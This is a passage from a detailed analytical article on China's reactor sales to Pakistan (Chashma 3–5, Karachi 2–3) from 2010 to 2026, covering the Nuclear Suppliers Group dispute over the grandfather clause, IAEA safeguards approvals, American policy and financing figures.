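Chinese officials said very little in public until the autumn of 2010. CNNC posted a notice of the financing agreement on its website on 1 March, but took down a statement about the deal after people began to ask questions. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, noted that China made no formal announcement before the NPT review conference ended in May. Several governments at the conference had called the American deal with India a dangerous precedent, so it would have been a bad time to announce another sale to a country outside the treaty.

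When Chinese officials did comment, they defended the sale on narrow grounds. On 8 July a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China's nuclear cooperation with Pakistan was "completely for peaceful purposes and subject to IAEA safeguard and supervision". India's Ministry of External Affairs quoted this statement to parliament that December. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that the deal "goes along well with the international obligations" of both countries.

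On 21 September another foreign ministry spokesperson, Jiang Yu, gave the first firm official confirmation and the first specific legal ground. "This project is based on an agreement signed between the two countries in 2003", she said, according to Dawn's *Beijing confirms plan for 2 N-reactors* (2010). That was a year before China joined the NSG, so the grandfather clause might apply. She also said that China had notified the IAEA and invited it to inspect the project.

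Pakistani officials made the same points about peaceful use and inspection. Abdul Basit, the foreign ministry's spokesman, described the cooperation with China as "for peaceful purposes under the IAEA safeguards". This was true of the reactors at Chashma, but the other suppliers' objection concerned Pakistani sites that were closed to inspectors. Joshi cites some Indian analysts who thought the new reactors would add little to Pakistan's arsenal, which depended on its enrichment plant at Kahuta, the reactors at Khushab and its stock of uranium.

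Pakistan also argued that it needed the electricity. In October 2008, Qureshi presented the agreement as help with an energy crisis, VOA's *China to Help Pakistan Build 2 Power Plants* reported, and American officials repeatedly acknowledged the shortage. But an analyst at the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told The Christian Science Monitor's *Fallout of US-India nuke deal* that Pakistan had cheaper and quicker ways to produce power, and so must have had another motive for the deal. Carnegie analysts estimated in 2011 that the two units would cover only about a fifth of the shortfall, and not for at least six years.

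The two small reactors would make a useful contribution by covering a fifth of Pakistan's electricity shortfall, and China's offer to lend most of the money made them easier to finance than other power stations. The energy argument therefore explains fairly well why Pakistan wanted them. It does not justify exempting them from the NSG's rule, since any country short of electricity could make the same argument.

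Pakistani officials were much more open than Chinese ones about parity with India. When Qureshi announced the deal, he praised China as a country that "has clearly spoken against the discriminatory nature of that understanding" between the United States and India. Rediff reported that he also said China thought Pakistan should get a similar nuclear deal. Both remarks are a Pakistani minister's account of Chinese views. Joshi writes that Chinese officials cited the Indian deal to justify their own, but the public statements from June to September 2010 mention only peaceful use, inspection, international obligations and the 2003 agreement.

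The two governments had different reasons for what they left out. If the 2003 agreement covered the new reactors, China needed no exemption, and the NSG's exemption for India was irrelevant. If China cited India's case, other members could reply that the United States had asked the group for permission and that China should do the same. Pakistan did not belong to the NSG and did not have this problem. Since 2005 it had also sought an agreement that would let it trade with every supplier, which the sale of two reactors under China's old agreement could not provide. When Japan held nuclear talks with India, Pakistan suggested that Japan consider a similar arrangement with Pakistan.

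The United States kept rejecting Pakistan's claim to parity with India. Richard Boucher, the assistant secretary of state for the region, said in October 2008 that the pact with India was "unique" and that one with Pakistan was "just not on the table". He offered help with coal, hydroelectric power and wind farms instead.

### Questions at Christchurch

The NSG first took up the sale at its annual meeting in Christchurch, New Zealand, in the last week of June 2010. Ten members asked China to explain the deal, according to The Washington Times (2010). The Chinese delegation read a statement that China's current and future nuclear trade would comply with its commitments to the NPT and the NSG, but did not explain how. In its public statement, the group mentioned only "the value of ongoing consultation and transparency", according to *Zardari in Beijing* (Pant, 2010).

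Robert Blake, Boucher's successor, had already said for the United States, in Beijing in May, that China would have to seek an exception from the group. In Horner's *China, Pakistan Set Reactor Deal*, a US official says that in 2004 China declared only Chashma 1 and 2 and mentioned no plan for more reactors there. After the Christchurch meeting, Noel Clay, a State Department spokesman, said that the new reactors appeared "to extend beyond cooperation that was 'grandfathered'" when China joined. If so, he said, China would need a specific exception, approved by consensus, "as was done for India".

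The British government said that "the time is not yet right for a civil nuclear deal with Pakistan", according to Global Issues' *White House Low-Key on China-Pakistan Nuke Deal* (2010). This was an objection to any sale, even if China followed the right procedure. The American statements were about procedure and left open what the United States would do if China asked for an exemption.

On 22 July 2010, Vann Van Diepen, the acting assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, testified before a House subcommittee. Ed Royce, a Republican from California, asked what position the administration took on the sale and whether it would oppose it. According to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Van Diepen answered yes, because "by definition, we don't support any activity that is inconsistent with the guidelines". Many accounts hold that Washington settled the matter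 that day. The Washington Times reported him as saying that the United States would vote against an exemption, and Kan reports the same, but the transcript is less definite.

A sale with an exemption would have been consistent with the guidelines, so this answer did not commit the United States to refusing one. When Royce then suggested that the United States could block the sale, Van Diepen corrected him, saying "what we can block is giving the exemption". If China went ahead without one, he said, the group could not stop it, and the United States could only make its opposition clear and try to persuade China. He thus claimed the power to veto an exemption but did not promise to use it, though China still had good reason to expect a veto.

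Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made the American position less clear that same week when she told journalists in Pakistan that the United States would "work with them on civil nuclear energy" and recalled that the agreement with India had taken years. A senior State Department official said that nuclear power might suit Pakistan at some point, but that American help would focus on other energy sources for now. The official added that Pakistan had much to do first because of A. Q. Khan's sales. Henry Sokolski, director of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, wondered whether the administration was blocking China so that it could set the terms of a Chinese sale itself.

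### Why China never asked for an exemption

Hibbs listed four options open to China in the summer of 2010: drop the sale, claim that the grandfather clause covered it, ask the NSG for an exemption, or ignore the guidelines. China claimed that the grandfather clause applied and never asked for an exemption. In March 2011, a European diplomat told Horner that a request was unlikely (*Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*).

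The simplest explanation for China not seeking an exemption is that the NSG might have refused. Any one of the 46 members could block the request, and Pakistan's record of passing on nuclear technology gave them a reason to. The Wall Street Journal's *China and Pakistan's Nuclear Collusion* (2013), a commentary critical of the sale, argued that a refusal would have left China much worse off than not asking. Building the reactors after a refusal would have openly defied a decision of the group. By relying on the grandfather clause, China could still claim that it was following the rules.

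Even a successful request would have required concessions. In 2008 the members had made India restate its commitments before they agreed, and Hibbs expected them to ask for something similar from China and Pakistan. He suggested, among other things, better security for Pakistan's nuclear sites and an end to Pakistan's obstruction of talks on a treaty to ban the production of more material for bombs. China could sell the reactors anyway, so it had no need to offer any of this.

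Asking for an exemption would also have damaged China's legal argument by suggesting that the 2003 agreement did not cover the new reactors, and China could hardly have relied on that agreement again if the request failed. These three reasons for not asking are inferences from China's position in the group, since Chinese officials said publicly only that the sale met their obligations. It is difficult, though, to think of a strong reason for asking. The main benefit of an exemption would have gone to Pakistan, which could then have bought from other suppliers as well.

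### The safeguards agreement

The NPT still required safeguards on the reactors, and the IAEA's board approved an agreement for Chashma 3 and 4 on 8 March 2011. The *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government* of Pakistan applies to the two power stations supplied by China, so the safeguards are item-specific, as at Chashma 1.

The board approved the agreement unanimously, even though India was a member, and an IAEA official called it "only a technical agreement", according to Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors*. The board's chairman for that year, Ansar Parvez, also headed the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which was buying the reactors, according to IAEA's *Board of Governors Elects New Chair* (2010). His position probably made little difference, since no member objected.

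The United States voted for inspections of the reactors even though it thought China should not be selling them. A State Department official told Horner that safeguards agreements give greater assurance that "civilian activities are not diverted to other purposes", and that the NSG was "the appropriate venue" for concerns about the transfer. Six months earlier in Vienna, Thomas D'Agostino, the American under secretary for nuclear security, had said that the United States would use the NSG to deal with such sales, but that all civil reactors should be under IAEA safeguards, according to Reuters' *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010).

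The distinction is sound because the IAEA's board decides whether the inspections planned for a reactor are good enough, while the suppliers decide among themselves who may buy one. If the United States expected China to build the reactors anyway, it was better off having them inspected.

In theory, a refusal by the IAEA board to approve the safeguards agreement might have delayed or stopped the sale, because China could not lawfully have supplied the reactors without one. But the United States would have needed other governments to join it in opposing the agreement. It would also have had to argue that a country outside the NPT should not open a civil reactor to inspectors, less than three years after urging the same board to approve India's agreement. Refusing inspections to punish a sale would also have given other countries a reason to keep inspectors out.

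The result suited China because the sale passed the only international body whose approval the treaty required, and the objections went to a group that could not stop it.

### Limits on American pressure

Back in Beijing ten days after the board's decision, Blake told reporters that the United States expected China to keep the commitments it had made in 2004 and that new reactors at Chashma "would be inconsistent with those commitments". He also said that Pakistan faced severe power shortages and that other countries should do as much as possible to help. But he had not raised the sale in his talks with Chinese officials, according to The Hindu's *U.S. to give China a pass on NSG commitments*.

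The Hindu went too far in concluding that the United States would no longer oppose the sale or question China about its commitments. The State Department was still asking China to present the details to the NSG, and American diplomats raised the matter there again in June. The stated American position had not changed since the middle of 2010, but the United States made little effort to press it. Briefings on President Barack Obama's meeting with Chinese leader Hu Jintao in April 2010 did not mention the dispute, and American officials did not raise it publicly at the two countries' annual strategic dialogue in May 2011.

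In the spring of 2010 the administration also wanted China to support new United Nations sanctions against Iran, put more pressure on North Korea and raise the value of its currency. Relations had only just recovered from a winter of quarrels over the currency and American arms sales to Taiwan. Hibbs thought these were compelling reasons for Washington to put up with the reactor sale.

The war in Afghanistan made the administration cautious towards Pakistan as well. American forces there depended on supply routes through Pakistan, and the United States wanted Pakistani help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Joshi judged that these concerns were probably a bigger reason for Washington's acquiescence than Pakistan's need for electricity, which American officials cited in public.

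It is unclear how much each of these reasons mattered. China voted for the Iran sanctions in June 2010. If the need for that vote had been the main obstacle to American pressure over Chashma, the pressure might have grown afterwards, but it did not grow much. However, the United States still needed China to carry out the sanctions, and the war continued. All these explanations come from outside analysts and journalists. No official said publicly that the administration had traded Chashma for help elsewhere.

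The exemption for India weakened the American case more directly. Hibbs wrote that China could have blocked it in 2008 but went along under pressure, so it could reasonably expect the same consideration in return, "given that it was Washington that started changing the rules". American officials' formal answer was that the United States had asked the group first. That may have persuaded other suppliers, but it did little to counter China's position that it had no need to ask.

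The United States had no good means of putting pressure on China. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation thought the sale would probably go ahead unless Washington made "a very, very attractive offer", and there is no sign that it made one. Hibbs advised the United States against trying to remove China from the NSG. About 60 percent of the reactors then under construction in the world were in China, and Chinese companies were preparing to export. Outside the group, China could ignore the other suppliers altogether. American companies were also deeply involved in China's own reactor programme, so a cut in nuclear trade would have hurt them too.

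India, the country with the most reason to object, did not press the matter far either. Its government raised its concerns with China and asked for clarity but did not publicly oppose the sale.

### Noordwijk and after

Many European governments did not believe the old agreement covered the new reactors, but they had no plan to stop the sale. The diplomat who spoke to Horner in March 2011 said many countries were "uneasy" and that "we are really struggling with this issue". Some officials had begun considering what they might get in return for accepting the sale. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, suggested asking China to insist on high standards of safety and physical protection. A Dutch official, Henk Cor van der Kwast, mentioned a Chinese declaration of commitments, like the one India had made in 2008.

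The NSG met again on 23 and 24 June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The United States and European countries expressed concern and asked for more information. The Chinese delegates replied that Chashma 3 and 4 came under the agreement the group had accepted in 2004, and that they felt no need to go further, according to diplomats quoted by Dawn (2011). The group's public statement did not mention Chashma, which one European official called "a very sensitive topic."

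One diplomat at Noordwijk proposed a compromise in which China would promise to sell no more reactors after these two without the group's approval. If China did so, the diplomat said, "that is possibly a price worth paying". Hibbs warned in the same report that a policy of "don't ask, don't tell" would badly damage the NSG's credibility. China made no such promise publicly, and neither China nor Pakistan made the concessions on bomb material that some analysts in Washington had hoped for.

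By then workers were already building Chashma 3, the reactor the suppliers were arguing about. They had begun it that spring, and they started on Chashma 4 in December. China and Pakistan finished each reactor within about six years, sooner than the eight years in Pakistan's first plan.

| | Chashma 3 | Chashma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | Spring 2011 | 18 December 2011 |
| First sustained chain reaction | 1 August 2016 | 15 March 2017 |
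| Connection to the grid | 15 October 2016 | 25 June 2017 |
| Start of commercial operation | 6 December 2016 | 19 September 2017 |

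## Whether the grandfather clause covers the Chinese sales

China's legal defence of Chashma 3 and 4 reached the other suppliers in fragments. Put together, the public statements and diplomats' accounts of closed meetings contain three premises:

- China had an agreement with Pakistan before it joined the NSG on 27 May 2004.
- The grandfather clause, paragraph 4(c) of the guidelines, exempts that agreement from the full-scope safeguards rule.
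- The two new reactors fall under that agreement.

If any of these is false, the sale needed an exemption. China certainly had an old agreement with Pakistan, so the dispute is mostly about how much an old agreement can cover. That depends partly on which agreement China meant, and accounts differ.

### Four dates for the old agreement

Sources give different dates for the agreement behind the Chashma sales. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traces the cooperation to a 1985 accord, while Patil (2015) dates it to 15 September 1986. In May 2010, Curtis and Hamisevicz (2010) reported that China traced the new reactors to a 1991 deal for the first one. In July, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2010) wrote that China was privately relying on a contract from the 1980s. In September, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Yu, cited a 2003 agreement.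 Only the 2003 date comes from a named Chinese official, so the others may reflect confusion among outsiders rather than changes in China's argument.

The accords of 1985 and 1986 are probably the same document. The 1993 safeguards agreement for Chashma 1, which the IAEA published, mentions an "Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy" between China and Pakistan, which is good evidence that the accord exists. Patil gives the 1986 agreement the same title and says that it runs indefinitely and remained the basis for cooperation after 2004.

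The IAEA document does not date this cooperation agreement or quote its terms, but it records that China agreed to supply the reactor "pursuant to an arrangement under the Co-operation Agreement". The same sentence appears in the safeguards agreements that the IAEA circulated in 2007 for Chashma 2 and in 2017 for two much larger reactors at Karachi. China and Pakistan therefore had one standing framework and made a separate arrangement for each sale.

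This pattern partly supports China's case, since China did sell reactors under the framework and did not invent it for the dispute. But if each reactor needed its own arrangement, the framework alone probably did not oblige China to supply any of them.

The 1991 deal is a weaker basis for the new sales. According to Joshi's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal*, it was for Chashma 1. Curtis and Hamisevicz report that China had earlier justified Chashma 2 by arguing that the original deal included a second reactor. Even if it did, that reactor was Chashma 2, and the deal would have had to promise a third and a fourth to cover the new sales. None of these accounts mentions such a promise. The Bush administration reportedly rejected the argument and told China that the NSG would have to approve the new sale.

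The 2003 agreement, the one China cited officially, is the least understood. Dawn reported that Jiang described it as an agreement "about cooperation in the nuclear power field", which could mean a general treaty, a plan for several reactors or a preliminary deal for Chashma 2. According to NDTV, the Arms Control Association later called it a contract that the two countries negotiated in 2003, which would be a different kind of document. It may have been the "arrangement" for Chashma 2 that the IAEA's text mentions without a date, in which case it would help China's case only if it also promised further reactors.

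Accounts differ on when the two governments first discussed Chashma 3 and 4. Hibbs wrote in June 2010 that Pakistan had sought them since 2004. Joshi writes that attempts to add to the first two reactors began several years before the American plan for India, announced in July 2005. If Joshi is right, the 2003 agreement could well have mentioned more reactors. But a mention would not be enough for the grandfather clause to cover the sales if the two sides had only agreed to keep talking.

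### What counts as an agreement

For suppliers that had adhered to the guidelines by 3 April 1992, paragraph 4(c) exempts "agreements or contracts" drawn up by that date. A separate sentence covers countries that adhered later, and it mentions only agreements. In the version that the IAEA circulated in 2011, the full-scope policy for these countries "only applies to agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence".

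The drafters may simply have shortened the phrase, but if they left the word out on purpose, the omission favours China. If "agreement" means a treaty between governments and excludes commercial contracts, the 2010 reactor contracts are not agreements drawn up after China joined. The full-scope policy then does not apply to them, and China may go on signing such contracts under its old treaty for as long as it lasts. If "agreement" means any binding deal, each new contract is a new agreement, and the policy applies to it.

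Even the meaning that favours China leaves it with a difficulty, because the new reactors rested on government agreements as well as company contracts. The two governments signed an agreement on the reactors in Beijing in October 2008 and agreed on the financing in February 2010, years after China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China would have to argue that these later agreements carried out the old one. That could be true if the old agreement promised the reactors, but if it promised only general cooperation, the 2008 agreement looks like a new agreement in any ordinary sense of the word.

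Paragraph 4(d) offers some support to each side. It sets conditions for transfers "under agreements" to which the full-scope policy does not apply, so the drafters expected suppliers to keep delivering goods under old agreements for some time. This makes it hard to argue that a framework agreement can never qualify. But the duty to strive for full-scope safeguards is evidence that the drafters wanted the grandfather clause to be a way to finish old business, even though the duty is too loose for anyone to prove that China breached it.

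The American government described the clause in those terms before China joined the NSG. In May 2004 John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told Congress that the rules had always allowed for "the completion of agreements and contracts entered into before NSG membership". A supplier can complete an agreement to build a reactor, but it is hard to say what completing an open-ended framework would mean.

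The broad reading would also let a country about to join sign an indefinite cooperation agreement with every customer it hoped to have, so that the full-scope rule would never restrict its sales to any of them. The drafters are unlikely to have accepted that. The clause exists so that new members can keep promises they have already made, and a framework agreement does not promise any particular reactor. When Russia faced a similar question in 2007, it declined to use its 1988 agreement with India to cover more reactors. This is some evidence that another interested supplier read the clause narrowly, although the Soviet agreement was for two reactors and not for cooperation in general.

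China had accepted a related principle as a member of the NPT. The treaty's review conference reaffirmed in its consensus document of May 2010 that "new supply arrangements" should require full-scope safeguards. The Arms Control Association argued that the sale of Chashma 3 contradicted this, NDTV reported. The phrase "new supply arrangements" resembles the IAEA's term for each reactor deal under the old framework. China could reply that it made the arrangement before the conference, since officials of its state nuclear company claimed in March 2010 to have already signed the contract. That reply would not help much, because the conference was restating an existing principle.

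### The hearing before China joined

On 18 May 2004, nine days before China's admission, Wolf answered questions from the House Committee on International Relations. The transcript, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), is the most useful public record of what the US government knew at the time.

Wolf explained that the United States had asked China in 1995 to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee. China chose the committee because the NSG's rule would have forbidden its ongoing supply of Chashma 1. By May 2002 China had begun asking how the NSG treated existing contracts, and in the autumn of 2003 Chinese officials in Vienna asked the Americans how the grandfather clause worked. So China was studying the clause in the year it signed the agreement it later cited. It may have drafted that agreement with the clause in mind, which the clause does not forbid. If so,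 the text is more likely to have promised further reactors.

China applied to join the NSG on 26 January 2004 and told the IAEA the same day that it would follow the guidelines "once admitted into NSG". The condition mattered because paragraph 4(c) exempts agreements made before a country adheres to the guidelines. If China had accepted them outright in January, its contract for Chashma 2 would have come too late, and it would have needed an older agreement to justify that reactor as well. As it was, China signed the contract just in time, on 5 May according to Kan or 4 May according to the Arms Control Association.

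The timing of the Chashma 2 contract slightly weakens the broad reading. If the framework from the 1980s already exempted every reactor that China might sell under it, China had no need to sign the contract before joining. But it may have signed early out of caution, or the negotiations may have happened to end then.

Wolf told the committee that the clause would cover Chashma 2. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat, accepted this but warned that China might one day justify more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He said that before China was admitted to the NSG, he expected a written and exclusive account of what the Pakistani contract covered. This was six years before the dispute over Chashma 3 and 4 reached the group.

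The administration had no such account at the time of the hearing. Wolf said it had asked China for prompt information on any continuing projects it wished to grandfather, including Chashma 2, and he knew of no reply. Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he was not aware that anyone had asked for it. Ackerman compared this to letting in someone who claimed to have a warrant without asking to see it. Wolf answered that the contract might be commercially sensitive and that the United States had little power to stop the sale.

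Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, asked whether the same deal would break the rules if China made it after joining. Wolf said no, because "the contract will be grandfathered". Read literally, this would support China's later position, but Wolf seems to have meant the contract China had just signed. He also wrote in his statement that China had promised to give the NSG the particulars of Chashma 2, though the guidelines did not yet require it to do so. If China mentioned only that reactor when it joined, it did not break a duty to disclose others.

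### What China told the group

Accounts of what happened next at the NSG's meeting in Sweden come mostly from unnamed sources. They agree that the group accepted Chashma 2 but differ on whether China ruled out any more reactors.

| Account | Basis | What happened in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbs, June 2010 | Not stated | China said an existing agreement committed it to build Chashma 2 |
| American official, 2010 | One unnamed official | China declared Chashma 1 and 2 and mentioned no plan for more |
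| Horner, April 2011 | "Several accounts" | The group agreed that the clause covered Chashma 2 but no later reactors |
| Hibbs, June 2011 | Unnamed people who were present | China listed its remaining exports and said it would sell no reactors after Chashma 2 |

The accounts became more definite as the dispute went on, perhaps because more witnesses came forward, or because people remembered the meeting in light of what China did later. Joshi states the Chinese disclaimer as fact, but the footnote leads back to Hibbs, so Joshi does not independently confirm it. The Arms Control Association wrote more cautiously that members "widely understood" the clause to cover only the first two reactors. An understanding among the other members is weaker evidence than a statement by China.

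In March 2011, a European diplomat suggested to Horner that the NSG might seek a "more explicit" Chinese commitment to stay within the guidelines than the one of 2004. This implies that China gave some commitment when it joined, but that its wording left room for argument. The remark is more consistent with a list of projects and a general assurance than with a flat promise to sell no more reactors.

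The American government's language was also cautious. In June 2010 Philip Crowley, a State Department spokesman, said only that the sale "appears" to go beyond what the group had grandfathered, according to The Express Tribune's *Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG* (2010). In March 2011 Washington was still waiting for the details it had requested. If American officials had had a complete written list from 2004, they could have quoted it. They may have kept quiet because the NSG's meetings are confidential, but the repeated requests suggest that the record was less clear than Hibbs's sources remembered.

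One piece of contrary evidence is a statement on NSG matters that the German government gave to its parliament. A Carnegie Endowment analysis in July 2011 concluded that, if the statement was complete, the United States had been badly wrong about China's position in 2010 and as early as 2004. Germany's government was in a position to know, because Germany was a member of the group when China joined. But the statement may well have been incomplete, since a government may leave things out when it tells parliament about confidential talks.

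*PRC/Pakistan* (2006), a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, describes a conversation with Wang Xilin, who worked on Pakistan at the Chinese foreign ministry. Two years after China joined the NSG, he told American diplomats that talk of additional reactors was "nonsense" and that China would strictly keep its obligations to the group. His remarks most naturally suggest that he thought such a sale would break those obligations. But he was a fairly junior official denying a rumour, and he may have meant only that China had not agreed to a sale. In the same cable, a contact at the Pakistani embassy said that "no one should be surprised" if the two countries did reach an agreement.

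At the NSG's June 2011 meeting, China treated the group's 2004 decision as covering a whole agreement and every reactor under it, to judge by a diplomat's account in The Express Tribune's *West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties*. The other members believed they had accepted only one more reactor. Kan's account supports the other members' view, since it bases the exemption for Chashma 2 on the contract China signed before joining. That contract qualified by itself, so the group could accept it without ruling on the framework behind it.

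### Which reading is stronger

No court or committee can decide between these readings. Wolf told Congress in 2004 that the NSG was "not a treaty group" and that its members interpreted the guidelines differently. Patil writes that the group could not reach consensus on whether China's claim was valid. Under the safeguards agreements for the Chashma reactors, three arbitrators can make binding decisions, but only in disputes between Pakistan and the IAEA about the agreements themselves, not on whether China was allowed to sell the reactors.

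Some members may not have wanted to settle whether the clause covered the sales. According to Global Issues, Hibbs said in June 2010 that some governments regarded grandfathering as the least damaging outcome, although it "may not be credible". Accepting China's claim would let them avoid both an open breach of the guidelines and a second exemption like India's. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they thought China was right.

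The stronger reading of the clause is the narrower one, under which an old agreement exempts a reactor only if it committed the supplier to provide that reactor. This reading fits the purpose of the clause, the duty in paragraph 4(d), the description the United States gave in 2004 and China's haste to sign for Chashma 2. China's best argument is the missing word "contracts", and a careful lawyer could defend the broad reading from the text alone. But that reading would let a single framework agreement exempt a customer from the rule indefinitely.

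Even on the narrower reading, China might have been within the rules. If the 2003 agreement promised Chashma 3 and 4, China was keeping a promise it had made before it joined the group, and the sale needed no exemption. China was relying on the grandfather clause and could have shown the other members the relevant passage of the agreement when they asked, but it apparently did not. This is only modest evidence that the passage did not exist, because governments often keep such agreements secret for ordinary reasons. Based on what is publicly known, Chashma 3 and 4 probably did need the group's permission.

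The text of the 2003 agreement, including any annexes, would be the best evidence of whether the grandfather clause covers the sales. If the agreement committed China to supply the two reactors, China would have a good case, but if it only promised cooperation in general terms, China would have to rely on the broad reading of paragraph 4(c). The NSG's record of the 2004 meeting also matters. If it shows that China clearly said it would sell no reactors after Chashma 2, that would count against the sale even if the 2003 agreement had promised more, because China would have given up a right under the grandfather clause in order to join.

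## Karachi 2 and 3 and Chashma 5

At Noordwijk in 2011, one diplomat hoped China would promise not to sell Pakistan any more reactors after Chashma 4 without the NSG's approval. China then agreed to sell more, in a deal that *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* (Hibbs, 2013) dates to mid-2013. The deal led to two reactors at Karachi, and China has since begun building another at Chashma, its seventh reactor in Pakistan. The NSG did not approve any of these three reactors.

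### A new site and a larger design

At the end of August 2013, CNNC signed contracts in Shanghai with the companies that would help it build the Karachi plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Contracts for new Pakistan reactors*. CNNC had agreed to deliver the completed plant. Its subsidiary China Zhongyuan Engineering was again the main contractor, and other Chinese firms that had worked at Chashma took part.

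Karachi lies on the coast, far south of Chashma. Before Karachi 2 and 3, its only power reactor was a small Canadian one that had run since 1971. China supplied the ACP-1000 for the new plant, a design it had never exported before. Each unit generates 1,100 megawatts, more than three times as much as Chashma 3 or 4. Many sources call the units Hualong One or HPR1000, the names CNNC now uses for the design.

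The change of site and design made the sale harder to defend as part of an earlier commitment. A 2003 agreement might have covered more small reactors at Chashma, but it is unlikely to have covered a design that China was only starting to export ten years later. China almost certainly needed the broad reading of the grandfather clause to justify the Karachi sale.

Chinese officials nevertheless became more open about the sales than in 2010. In February 2015 Wang Xiaotao, a vice-minister at China's planning agency, said that China had helped Pakistan build six reactors with a total capacity of 3.4 million kilowatts. That total must include both Karachi reactors, which were not yet under construction. Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* called this the first detailed disclosure by a Chinese official.

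Construction of Karachi 2 began in August 2015 and of Karachi 3 in May 2016, according to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. The IAEA's board approved safeguards for both reactors on 8 March 2017, about a year and a half after work on the first began. This broke no rule. The IAEA's published safeguards agreement covers the fuel and the nuclear parts of the plant, such as the pressure vessel, the control rods and the coolant system. It requires detailed inspection arrangements to be in force six months before any of these reach Pakistan, but ordinary concrete work can start earlier. If the board had wanted to refuse safeguards, however, the plant would already have been partly built.

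Karachi 2 began supplying the grid in 2021 and Karachi 3 in 2022. The old Canadian reactor closed in 2021, so all of Pakistan's operating power reactors are now Chinese.

### Chashma 5

The plan for a fifth reactor at Chashma is older than the Karachi deal. China and Pakistan first signed a construction agreement for it in November 2010, according to World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* (2023), while other suppliers were still asking about Chashma 3 and 4. CNNC and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission signed a cooperation agreement for the unit in November 2017. In February 2023 the commission announced that it had signed the final contracts. On 20 June the two sides signed a memorandum that Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, valued at $4.8 billion, according to Shahzad's *Pakistan and China Sign $4.8 Billion Nuclear Power Plant Deal* (2023). All of these agreements came after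 China joined the NSG.

Chashma 5, a 1,200-megawatt Hualong One, will be the largest reactor in the country. Officials broke ground at a televised ceremony in July 2023. Pakistan's regulator issued the construction licence on 26 December 2024, and workers poured the first concrete four days later. The guests that day included China's ambassador, a vice-president of CNNC and the head of the Strategic Plans Division, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*. The division is the military body that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Its head's attendance illustrates how close the civil and military sides of Pakistan's nuclear establishment are, though it does not show that the reactor will serve the weapons programme.

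The IAEA's board approved safeguards for Chashma 5 on 4 March 2026, and Pakistan and the agency signed the agreement on 16 September, according to Pakistan Observer's *Responsible nuclear state* (2026). On 10 November a crane lifted the inner dome onto the reactor building. Sharif, who attended, said the work was ahead of schedule. The target for first power is September 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026).

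### Why the prices differ

Published prices for Chashma 5 range from $3.5 billion to $4.8 billion, as Huang (2023) noted in *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan*. Sharif announced the higher figure in June 2023. Five weeks later, a government committee approved the project at a "rationalised" cost of 1,048 billion rupees, or $3.7 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Pakistan formalises Chashma 5 approval*. The committee may have cut the estimate, or Sharif's figure may include fuel or interest that the approved budget leaves out. The $100 million Chinese discount reported in Chinascope's *China Will Build a New Nuclear Power Plant for Pakistan* explains little of the gap.

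The project's estimated cost in rupees rose by about half between early 2021 and 2023, but its cost in dollars probably did not rise, because the rupee lost more than a third of its value against the dollar over that period. Pakistan's planners had put the cost at 689 billion rupees in early 2021 and 767.6 billion later that year.

AidData's *Chinese government pledges sellers credit for Chashma Nuclear Power Project Unit 5*, part of an American database of Chinese lending, gives a still lower figure of just under $3 billion, which covers only the Chinese credit. Pakistan approved the use of this credit in July 2023, but AidData found no evidence of a signed loan agreement. Most of the $4.8 billion that Sharif called an investment is credit that Pakistan will have to repay.

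Sources also give two figures for the cost of the Karachi plant. Curtis (2013), in *U.S. Should Press China to Abide by NSG Rules*, put it at about $9.6 billion, with a soft loan from China covering 80 percent. Deccan Chronicle gives $6.5 billion, sometimes as the cost of the plant and sometimes as the amount of Chinese assistance. If $6.5 billion was the amount of assistance, it roughly matches the loan Curtis described.

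China's share of the financing has changed little across the three deals. It was 82 percent for Chashma 3 and 4 and reportedly 80 percent for Karachi 2 and 3, and the credit in Pakistan's budget for Chashma 5 comes to 78 percent.

### The seven reactors

The capacities below are gross, so they include the electricity that each plant uses itself.

| Unit | Contract | First power to the grid | Capacity | IAEA board approved safeguards | China's defence of the sale |
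|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 1991 | 2000 | 325 MW | June 1992 | None needed, as China was outside the NSG |
| Chashma 2 | May 2004 | 2011 | 325 MW | November 2006 | It signed the contract before joining |
| Chashma 3 | 2010 | 2016 | 340 MW | March 2011 | Agreement of 2003 |
| Chashma 4 | 2010 | 2017 | 340 MW | March 2011 | Agreement of 2003 |
| Karachi 2 | 2013 | 2021 | 1,100 MW | March 2017 | Peaceful use, IAEA inspection and "NSG's principles" |
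| Karachi 3 | 2013 | 2022 | 1,100 MW | March 2017 | Same as for Karachi 2 |
| Chashma 5 | 2023 | Due September 2030 | 1,200 MW | March 2026 | Long-standing claim that the grandfather clause covers its exports to Pakistan |

China's stated defence became less specific as the reactors became larger. In August 2016 Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokesperson, defended the cooperation in general terms as peaceful, under IAEA supervision and in line with the NSG's principles. The Arms Control Association reported that year that China still relied on its older argument about the 2003 deal. For Chashma 5, Huang mentions only the standing claim.

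### Objections from 2013 to 2026

The State Department had hedged its objection to Chashma 3 and 4 but was firmer about Karachi. A department official said in 2013 that the new sale "extends beyond cooperation that was 'grandfathered'" and that China's growing nuclear trade with Pakistan "raises serious concerns", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*.

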